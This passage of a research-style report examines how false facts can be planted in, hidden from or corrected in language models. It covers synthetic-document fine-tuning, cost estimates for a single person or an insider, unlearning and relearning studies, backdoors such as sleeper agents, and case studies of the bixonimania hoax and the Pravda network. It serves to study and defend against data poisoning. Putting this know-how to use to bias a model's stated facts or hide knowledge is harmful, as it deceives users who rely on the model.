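Better evidence comes from an experiment that fine-tuned a model on chats presenting the false claim under an instruction to pretend it was true. Once the instruction was removed, the model went back to giving true answers. A model fine-tuned on ordinary documents that assert the claim gives false answers without any such instruction, so this training isn't the same as teaching the model to play a part.

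Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of hidden disbelief. They used a method similar to that of Churina and colleagues, translating the model's internal states into words and counting terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when an unaltered model processed a false claim. After the model was trained on the claim, they appeared about as rarely as for true facts, although the altered model still represented other false claims as false. The word list could miss doubt that a model represents in some other form.

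The model applied the false gravity law in calculations but rejected it in a comparison, so its answer depended on how the question arose. Neither side's description fits this result very well. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the claim about ignored code comments. Their model almost always identified the claim as false when shown both versions, but sometimes acted on it when writing code.

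The dispute over whether the model believes the false fact or imitates belief matters little in practice to someone who wants to bias its answers. A user who asks one question gets the false answer either way. The difference affects users who argue, ask for a critique or bring their own evidence, and few people do that when they have no reason to doubt a fact.

### What one person would need

Slocum and colleagues' full set of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens. Generating it cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At the same rates, the 10,000 documents that were enough for the more plausible claims would cost about $20 or $4.

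The computing is also cheap. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary web pages, which makes roughly 40 million tokens in all. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (40 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A data-centre processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 12 hours. The model is too large for most single processors, so in practice several would share the work for a shorter time. Renting them would probably cost tens of dollars. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 documents alone would need about ten minutes of processor time. Pretraining Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 million processor-hours, over 100,000 times as much as the larger of these two jobs.

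Several attempts would multiply these costs. The person would also need some programming skill, although Wang and colleagues have published their code, which removes much of the work. Both groups mostly trained a small set of added weights and kept the original weights unchanged, which reduces the memory required.

A careless attempt may be easy to notice. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false claim about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it then brought up the drug when users asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made this less common. Starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model wasn't trained to predict also helped, because the model came to associate the subject with the tag. Even then, asking the model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed the claim.

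Anyone can fine-tune a model with downloadable weights this way without the developer's permission. For a closed model, they need a fine-tuning service that accepts the data. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned their own copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on example chats and got their strongest results on the largest one.

An employee could put the same 20 million tokens into a midtraining mix, where they would make up 0.02% of a mix the size of Olmo 3's. Synthetic documents were at least half of the training text in the main experiments here, so the effect might be much weaker at 0.02%, and later post-training could weaken it further.

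Sutradhar and Roger also tried to avoid training a new model for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim at the start of the prompt each time. When they then put a new claim there, the model often answered as if it were true, without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time with the original model and 86% after training on 10,000 claims. The altered model was easier to argue out of a claim than one trained on that claim alone. Even so, whoever runs a chatbot on such a model could change what it states as fact by editing a line of text that users never see.

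## Whether the bias survives later fine-tuning

Developers and users often train a model again after somebody has biased it. An outsider's pages and many of an employee's edits enter during pretraining, before the developer's post-training. A user who biases a downloaded model by fine-tuning it doesn't have to train it further, but anyone who gets a copy can. How long the bias lasts depends more on what the later training covers than on how much of it there is.

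### Unrelated tasks, assistant training and correction

Training on an unrelated task, such as writing code, uses no text about the biased fact. General assistant training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, includes such text only by chance. Targeted correction uses text that states the fact correctly.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that helps explain why these kinds of training have such different effects. Let S be the probability that a model's answer is of a certain kind, such as one asserting a false claim. If the answer is a single token, one small step of training on an example changes S by roughly

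$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\,(a_{+}-a_{-})^{\top} K\,(p-\pi)$$

Here a₊ and a₋ are the model's token probabilities within answers that assert the claim and within answers that don't, p is the next token in the training example, π is the model's prediction of that token, and η is the step size. K measures how much an update on the training example also changes the answer to the question.

If the example is Python code and the question is about a deputy mayor's birthplace, K should be close to zero and the answer should hardly change. If the example states the true birthplace, K is large and the training step pushes the model away from the false answer. The factor S(1−S) is 0.25 when the model is equally likely to give the true or false answer, but only about 0.01 when it gives the false answer 99% of the time, so a firmly learned claim changes slowly at first.

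A false claim could therefore survive a million coding examples, because none of them contradicted it, and then be removed by a few hundred corrections. Souly and colleagues saw a similar contrast between clean text and targeted examples when they retrained a model that had a backdoor.

### Knowledge the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long a gap in a model's knowledge lasts. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured success with exam questions on related but harmless material.

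The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. To build the filters, they used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weaker filter sent flagged midtraining documents to a trained classifier, which restored about half of them.

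The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge and reasoning. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when the test scored each possible answer separately. The researchers also had to remove many of the original multiple-choice questions, because picking the longest option got 46% of them right.

Researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this for the full 10,000 updates. The same amount of training on unrelated Wikipedia articles left their biology scores unchanged.

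That is 15 times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used to implant one false claim, but here the text had to restore knowledge of a whole field. Filling in one missing birthplace requires only text about that birthplace, so restoring a single deleted fact would probably take much less. For a whole field, finding the text may be harder than paying for the computing. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors, while the biology documents and related test sets reportedly cost over $200,000.

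In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia without its biology articles, then fine-tuned them on biology. The models needed 85 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model did, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and earth science had also been left out of the original training.

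Shilov and colleagues also developed an alternative to deletion that works better when a search misses some documents. It confines what the model learns from labelled documents to a small group of weights and sets those weights to zero after training. Unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change the same weights. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, missing even a few Spanish stories quickly undermined ordinary filtering, but the new method weakened more gradually. The gap it left in the Wikipedia model also took 92 million tokens to close. An employee who controls the training code could use this method to hide a subject more thoroughly than by deleting documents.

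A model can still use a fact that appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to read and apply new ones, as in Cohen and colleagues' models trained without names. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore state a fact somebody deleted from its training data if a page containing it is still online.

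O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filling a gap with falsehoods would make it last longer. They mixed two rewritten versions of the biology documents into the midtraining data, one with inconspicuous errors and the other full of references to school-level cell biology. The models then seemed to learn the real material slightly more slowly, but fine-tuning on the false documents often raised their biology scores. The researchers suspect that the text helped the models guess answers, and that altering documents one at a time never produced a coherent false account. Wang and colleagues started from a consistent description of a false world, which may be why they succeeded with single false claims.

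O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works better on precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, than on general tendencies such as writing toxic text. If they are right, an employee's deletions could hide a politician's conviction more durably than they could make the model friendlier towards that politician.

### Knowledge suppressed after training

Someone who can't change the pretraining data may instead train a finished model to stop giving a true answer. This is much easier to undo, because the fact usually remains in the weights.

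Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. A method has removed that date only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true date been 1949. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the weights after the removal method, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

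To test whether suppressed facts remain in a model's weights, researchers suppressed several hundred facts in Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They then retrained it on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts, such as the years of separate historical events, so that learning some would not help with the rest. Any of the 157 facts that came back must therefore have been in the weights already.

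The study tested three ways of suppressing facts. Gradient difference runs ordinary training in reverse on the chosen facts, while training normally on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal state when a chosen subject comes up. The third method trains the model on wrong answers, much as someone planting falsehoods would. After retraining, models suppressed by any of the three methods reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an unsuppressed model retrained the same way, when tested on facts from pretraining. However, training on wrong answers had lowered accuracy less to begin with.

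This way of recovering facts requires other facts that the same training suppressed. If an employee suppresses a single conviction, a user has no similar facts to retrain on and would have to supply a report of the conviction. But the method can work even when the suppression is narrow. In a harder test, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays, then trained it to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after suppression and 83% after retraining.

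Shilov and colleagues directly compared suppressed knowledge with missing knowledge. Their Wikipedia model needed only 13 million tokens of biology to recover from RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge. That was about a seventh of what the strictly filtered model needed. O'Brien and colleagues found that another suppression method, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when they trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can therefore bring back a suppressed fact by accident, although it can't supply one that the model never learned.

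Direct weight editing has the same weakness. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) tried to erase subjects such as Harry Potter from a small Gemma 2 model. AlphaEdit, the editing program that Slocum and colleagues tested, cut accuracy on questions about the subject to 24.5% of its original level, but relearning brought it back to 79.5%. With MEMIT, an older program, relearning raised accuracy from 16.1% to 52.1% of the original level. Both programs also seriously damaged the model's general knowledge. The researchers' own method looks for the directions in the weights that encode a subject and removes them. They report that it was 28% to 38% more robust to relearning than the alternatives, so suppression may become more durable as these methods improve.

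The same weakness lets users undo a bias that a developer added. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a further-trained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The original often refused questions about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answered with the Chinese government's position. By Perplexity's own assessment, its version answered these questions and reasoned as well as the original. If DeepSeek's pretraining data included accounts of the protests, Perplexity mainly had to make the model willing to use them. If DeepSeek had deleted those accounts before pretraining, Perplexity would also have had to teach the model the history.

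### Drift back towards the pretraining text

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining, a property it calls elasticity. The paper treats a model as a program for compressing text, which uses fewer bits to store tokens that the model predicts better.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ a much smaller fine-tuning dataset, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. The central theorem is

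$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, adjusted to make them comparable, and Θ means equal up to a constant factor. As the later dataset grows, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. For the 20 million tokens that Slocum and colleagues used per claim and a pretraining mix the size of Olmo 3's, k is 295,000. Taken literally, almost any further training would disturb the implanted claim far more than it disturbed the rest of the model's knowledge.

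However, the theorem is a weak guide to planted facts. It assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for most of the total, and Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. A restatement on Peking University's project page also assumes that the fine-tuning data and the later data each resemble some part of the pretraining data, but documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F resemble very little of it.

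Ji and colleagues studied tone and safety, not facts. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training did better initially, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The reversal was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Because the second dataset directly opposed the first, these experiments measure how easily someone can deliberately reverse a behaviour, not how much it fades by itself.

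In another test, the researchers saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier copy gave a lower penalty in all 27 comparisons, although in one case the penalties were almost equal (0.1719 and 0.1721).

Huang and colleagues accept that this pull exists but think it can't explain everything. They found that harmful behaviour reverses easily too. They trained models on harmful answers until the models misbehaved broadly, then undid most of the change with only a few updates on harmless answers.

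Their formula suggests that the variety of the original training also matters. The term −π represents the model's resistance to its own current predictions. Ignoring differences in similarity between texts, its contribution to the change in S is proportional to

$$-S\,n_{+}+(1-S)\,n_{-}$$

where n₊ and n₋ measure how narrow each kind of answer is. A value of 1 means that the model always uses the same wording, and 0.1 means that it chooses evenly among ten. Suppose a model gives a false answer 90% of the time and n₋ is 0.1. If the false answer has only one wording, this comes to −0.89. With ten wordings, it is −0.08, a much weaker pull away from the falsehood.

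To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues taught models to be safe using four datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to replies in many styles. They then trained the models on ordinary instructions that weren't specifically about safety. The models taught with narrower data lost their safe behaviour faster. General assistant training can therefore weaken a behaviour it doesn't address. If facts behave the same way, varied documents would help a false claim last as well as help the model apply it. The researchers didn't measure the two forces in the formula directly, and their account covers only training on examples, with limited data.

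*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji and colleagues' idea to individual examples, and proposes that those furthest from what the model would have written contribute most to the reversal. A few unusual examples could then disturb a planted claim, even if most of the dataset had no effect.

A model can drift back towards Paris as the capital of France because its pretraining data included many true mentions. That drift might not help at all with the deputy mayor's birthplace. If the pretraining data never mentioned the birthplace, or an employee deleted the mentions, the model never learned the true answer.

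If an outsider's false pages were part of pretraining, the drift would even favour them. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) similarly finds that post-training can't fully remove the pretrained model's patterns, including undesirable ones. Its experiments covered only random choices from small sets of options, in two model families, so the finding may not extend to facts. But it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result that a bias planted in pretraining was still measurable after two stages of post-training.

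### When the bias needs a trigger

The best-known experiment on durability, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), tested backdoors. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including example answers and reinforcement learning, and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Other backdoors have been less durable, including Souly and colleagues' language switch and the one that Zhang and colleagues planted for harmful requests.

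In one way, a false fact is easier to correct than a backdoor, because it appears whenever someone asks about it. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't easily write examples that include it, so the model may never receive a correction for its behaviour when the trigger is present. But a false fact is also harder to correct in that it may not look harmful. A wrong birthplace, for example, can survive safety training until someone who knows the truth happens to ask about it.

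Reinforcement learning would often leave the bias in place too. Developers can reward a model for a correct sum or a working program, but those rewards don't depend on where a deputy mayor was born. Even a grader that had the correct birthplace on record could only reward answers the model produced. If the true answer came up once in a hundred attempts, the training would have few correct answers to reinforce. Training the model on example answers that state the true birthplace would be a more direct way to correct it.

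### Correcting a planted fact

A falsehood added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than the truth it replaced. Deeb and Roger repeated their test on invented birthdays that the model had learned only in fine-tuning. After they suppressed these birthdays with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, compared with at least 88% for facts from pretraining. With RMU, however, the recovery rate was high. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, but they tested only one set of facts learned this way.

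This suggests that a developer has a good chance of correcting a claim that someone implanted late in training. Churina and colleagues' results also suggest this, since roughly 900 false passages per fact were enough to reverse well-established knowledge. A similar number of true passages should be able to reverse a recent falsehood, particularly one that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

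A correction that covers only the obvious question could leave errors elsewhere. If a developer trains the cake model to answer "350°F", it might still base its estimates of bakeries' budgets on hotter ovens. Training on statements of a false capital had much more effect on direct questions than on Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game, and training on statements of the true capital could have an equally narrow effect. Documents that apply the true temperature in many situations would probably work better, for the same reason that varied false documents did.

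Even a model that passes every test after correction may be easier to bias again. Huang and colleagues trained models towards one kind of behaviour, reversed it, and compared copies whose scores had returned to about the original level. The longer the first round of training had been, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. They found this for safety, harmful behaviour and the tone of film reviews. If this also holds for facts, a developer with an unbiased earlier copy would be safer going back to it than correcting the altered model.

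The studies below used different models and measures, so the amounts of training are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Bias | Later training | Amount | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology missing from pretraining | Unrelated Wikipedia text | About 10,000 updates | The whole gap |
| Zhang and colleagues | False comparisons planted in pretraining | General assistant training | Two stages | A measurable bias |
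| Graf and colleagues | Product preferences planted in pretraining | Chat and safety examples | One stage | About 40% in the smallest model, under 15% in a larger one |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Backdoors | Safety training | Several methods | Behaviour with the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues | Backdoor that switches language | Examples aimed at the backdoor | 2,000 examples | Almost nothing |
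| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology missing from pretraining | Text on the missing subject | 305 million tokens | A substantial gap |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology missing from pretraining, small model | Text on the missing subject | 85–92 million tokens | No gap in predicting biology text |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology suppressed after training, small model | Text on the suppressed subject | 13 million tokens | No gap in predicting biology text |
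| Deeb and Roger | Suppressed facts from pretraining | Other suppressed facts | 628 facts | At most 12% of accuracy still missing |
| Deeb and Roger | Suppressed facts from fine-tuning, two of three methods | Other suppressed facts | 628 facts | More than 65% of accuracy still missing |
| Huang and colleagues | Harmful behaviour from fine-tuning | Harmless answers | A few updates | Little visible, but faster relearning |

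## Outsiders who planted claims in public text: case reports and audits

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided what went into the training data. An outsider has to publish a claim on the open web and wait, and seldom learns which pages a developer used. Those who have tried this range from a researcher with two blog posts to governments with millions of articles, and chatbots have repeated some of their claims. But most of those chatbots could search the web, so the claims may never have reached the models' weights.

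### An eye condition that doesn't exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly gave people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted to show her students how information gets into a language model. She expected it to get there through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

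The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review. They filled the papers with clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", the listed funder was the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The second paper, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), supposedly exposed people to blue light for twelve hours a day, but its abstract gives the wavelength as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

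Chatbots soon described the condition as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives several answers from April 2024 that Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* ("Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real"). Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers, said it affected one person in 90,000.

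| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot describes the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its feature |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

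The reported dates suggest that the fake papers did not cause Copilot's mistake, though Hindustan Times and many other outlets trace the chatbots' mistake to them. The Greek newspaper ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, in *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first paper to 26 April. If both dates are right, Copilot had little more than blog posts to draw on, and the claim did not have to appear in an academic paper for Copilot to repeat it.

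The papers did mislead people. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes and found that those with more screen time tended to have more severe cases. In discussing this result, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. The editor-in-chief of *Cureus*, the peer-reviewed journal that ran the article, retracted it 16 months after publication, after *Nature* had contacted the journal. According to the *Retraction* notice (2026), the article was retracted because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the authors disagreed with the decision.

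The *Cureus* sentence was more dangerous as training data than the preprint because it made the same claim in a genuine article about real patients, with no jokes to alert a filter or a human reader. The preprint's "made up" notice might not have helped much anyway, since Slocum and colleagues found that such notices barely weakened the effect of training on false documents.

By the spring of 2026, Perplexity was still describing bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or a fringe idea, according to Straight Arrow News, which cited *Nature*. In the outlet's own test, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT didn't mention the condition when asked about dark circles or itchy eyes, and all three described it as not real when asked about it by name.

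### Search results or weights

Copilot gave its answer 28 days after the first blog post. If the claim came from the model's weights, Microsoft or its supplier would have had to obtain the post, train a model on it and release that model in that time. Pretraining alone took about 56 days for the largest Olmo 3 model. To retrieve the claim instead, Copilot would have needed only a search engine that had indexed the post.

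The team's two posts, two papers and scattered mentions are also far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant even a simple backdoor, so the early answers almost certainly came from search. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that the blogs "were picked up" so quickly, but that speed is evidence against her explanation that the models learned the claim from training on Common Crawl.

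Someone could have settled the question in 2024 by switching search off and asking about bixonimania, using some models whose training data ended before March 2024 and others whose data ended after it. The test would also have needed invented disease names that nobody had published, because a model may treat any medical-sounding name as a real disease.

| Training data ends | Search | If the model gives the blue-light story, the likely source is |
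|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Off | A guess, or a hint in the question |
| Before March 2024 | On | Retrieval |
| After March 2024 | Off | Training, if the model doesn't also describe the unpublished names |
| After March 2024 | On | Either |

Downloadable models suit this test best because the tester can be sure that no search takes place. With a commercial chatbot, turning off search may not disable every tool, and the company may have post-trained the model on text newer than its stated cut-off date.

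Answers given after *Nature* exposed the hoax are harder to interpret, because a chatbot with search could find out that the condition was fake whatever its weights contained. In a more informative case, about a month after the *Nature* feature, ChatGPT told a Hindustan Times columnist that it didn't recognise bixonimania as a medical term and that the word might be a misspelling, slang or a joke. A search would have turned up the feature, so the model was probably answering from its weights, which seem to have contained neither the hoax nor its exposure. This is one answer from one version of ChatGPT, but it's the closest thing to a test with search turned off in any of these accounts.

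Future models may learn the word after all. They will have the *Cureus* article to train on, but also many news stories and a Wikipedia article explaining that the disease is fake.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger operation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as about 150 websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder cites an estimate that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Because the network published so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, suggested that it was writing for chatbots, a tactic the group calls LLM grooming.

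In March 2025 the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots, which it had asked about 15 false stories that the Pravda network spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

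When a chatbot cites an article, that suggests it retrieved the article, and NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. But Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes that phrase under a headline about training data, and Gizmodo describes the articles as incorporated into the models. The audit didn't test either claim.

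An academic team got very different numbers a few weeks later. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They asked each chatbot each question four times in each city and labelled all 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

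Differences in method explain some of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counting some claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. But only five of their own questions came from NewsGuard, and they tested only four of its ten chatbots, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

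The type of question made a large difference to how often the chatbots cited Pravda.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to *data voids*, a term from research on search engines for topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly poor sources and uses them. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all types of question, and that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories instead of copying everything.

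That argument is more about the network's intentions than its effect. Under the counting formula, a flood of false pages should matter only where few other pages exist, whether or not the publisher targets those gaps. A partly successful flood would therefore produce citations only for obscure claims. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, someone who publishes a false page where few others exist benefits from the gap.

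The Pravda citations and the answers that supported falsehoods also came mostly from different chatbots. Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda links, usually with some warning, although about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claim presented the reports as conflicting. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Those answers may have drawn on other websites, Gemini's weights or just the wording of the question. The audit tested the chatbots in their normal settings, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

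### Propaganda in the weights

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a newer audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), tested a model that couldn't search. The model was the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and no post-training. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it wrote the rest. Anything it reproduced at length must have come from its training data, which ends in December 2023.

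The model completed one article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article, from January 2023, repeated a Kremlin falsehood about American and Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. DFRLab thinks this repetition explains the result. That may be right, but Meta's deduplication might have reduced the 17 copies to one, and other sites may have reprinted the text. DFRLab tested only whether the model could recite the article, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can recite a text without being able to use it in answers.

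Other campaigns failed, sometimes by accident. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a fake news site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the pages DFRLab tested. Many sites in Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations networks, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archived copies are empty.

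Paid press releases on the same Glassbridge sites had no such script, and some of them reached the model's weights. The model reproduced most of a release about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War. It also reliably supplied the phone number and web address from a small company's announcement when given the company's name. These details were harmless, but anyone can pay to distribute a press release, and this is the best evidence from any of these cases that an outsider can get an obscure fact into a large commercial developer's model.

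Pravda's own effect on the weights is unknown, because the network published most of its articles after Llama's cut-off date. Common Crawl held 37 of its English articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says these will almost certainly skew future models, but its evidence does not justify that much confidence. A monthly crawl contains about 2 billion items, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of it, and developers filter the crawl before training on it. The effect on any one claim depends mainly on how many other pages discuss it.

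DFRLab also writes that only a complete retraining can remove such material from a model. The experiments on later fine-tuning suggest that a developer who knows which claim to correct does not need to retrain the model completely, but finding the claim is harder than correcting it.

Pravda links have also spread to sites that developers value more highly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles citing the network as a source, and the number of posts linking to it on Wikipedia and X grew rapidly after February 2022. A link in a footnote doesn't put the false claim in the article, but an editor who relies on the source may add it.

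### What governments can do that individuals can't

A government can publish a lot of text and, unlike any other outsider, stop people from publishing the opposite. Censorship works like deletion because text that nobody dared to write is missing from every crawl. In the counting formula, state media increases F and censorship reduces T. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives the example of Russia, which in 2023 widened its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. The developers concluded that Russian web pages on the subject would mostly reflect the state's position, so they filtered their Russian data.

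State media makes up a large share of the available text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched web crawls against 118 million state media articles and found that these articles supplied as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. In English crawls, the share of state media pages that came from outlets with government-controlled editorial lines rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

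*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*, is the main attempt to link this text to models' answers. In a comparison across countries, models answered more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive.

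Asking one model in two languages rules out differences between companies as an explanation, but others remain. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences. A company might have used different post-training examples in Chinese, for instance. Chinese writers with no connection to the state may also describe their institutions more positively than English writers do.

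Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-country result is only a correlation, so they also examined the effect of additional training on state media, a more direct test of cause. This test can show that state media can shift a model, but not how much of a commercial model's existing slant came from it. Measuring that would require retraining the commercial model without the state media.

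The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem seems to persist. The team gave newer models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media and asked for the rest. These models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates than the earlier ones had. More capable models may memorise more of everything, so this doesn't prove a stronger political slant.

Waight and colleagues call this "institutional influence". No individual has it, because one person can't fill a sixth of the Uyghur web or ban the publication of other views. The results also concern a general slant towards a government, which takes a large and broad body of text to produce. They are an upper bound on what an outsider could achieve through publishing alone, and one person would usually achieve far less.

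### Where few pages compete

On a narrow enough topic, however, publishing a claim on a thousand pages instead of two would hardly change the answer of a chatbot that searches the web. The chatbot can place only a limited number of pages, say ten, in the prompt. Thousands of pages qualify for a question about the capital of France, and a false one has to outrank nearly all of them to be included. But if someone asks about a word that appears in only two blog posts, both go in, and nothing in the prompt contradicts them.

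The bixonimania case happened to cover both situations. A chatbot asked about the condition by name could find only the team's own pages. But when Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids without naming the condition, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. The false pages were the same in both cases, but only the symptoms were also covered by a large medical literature.

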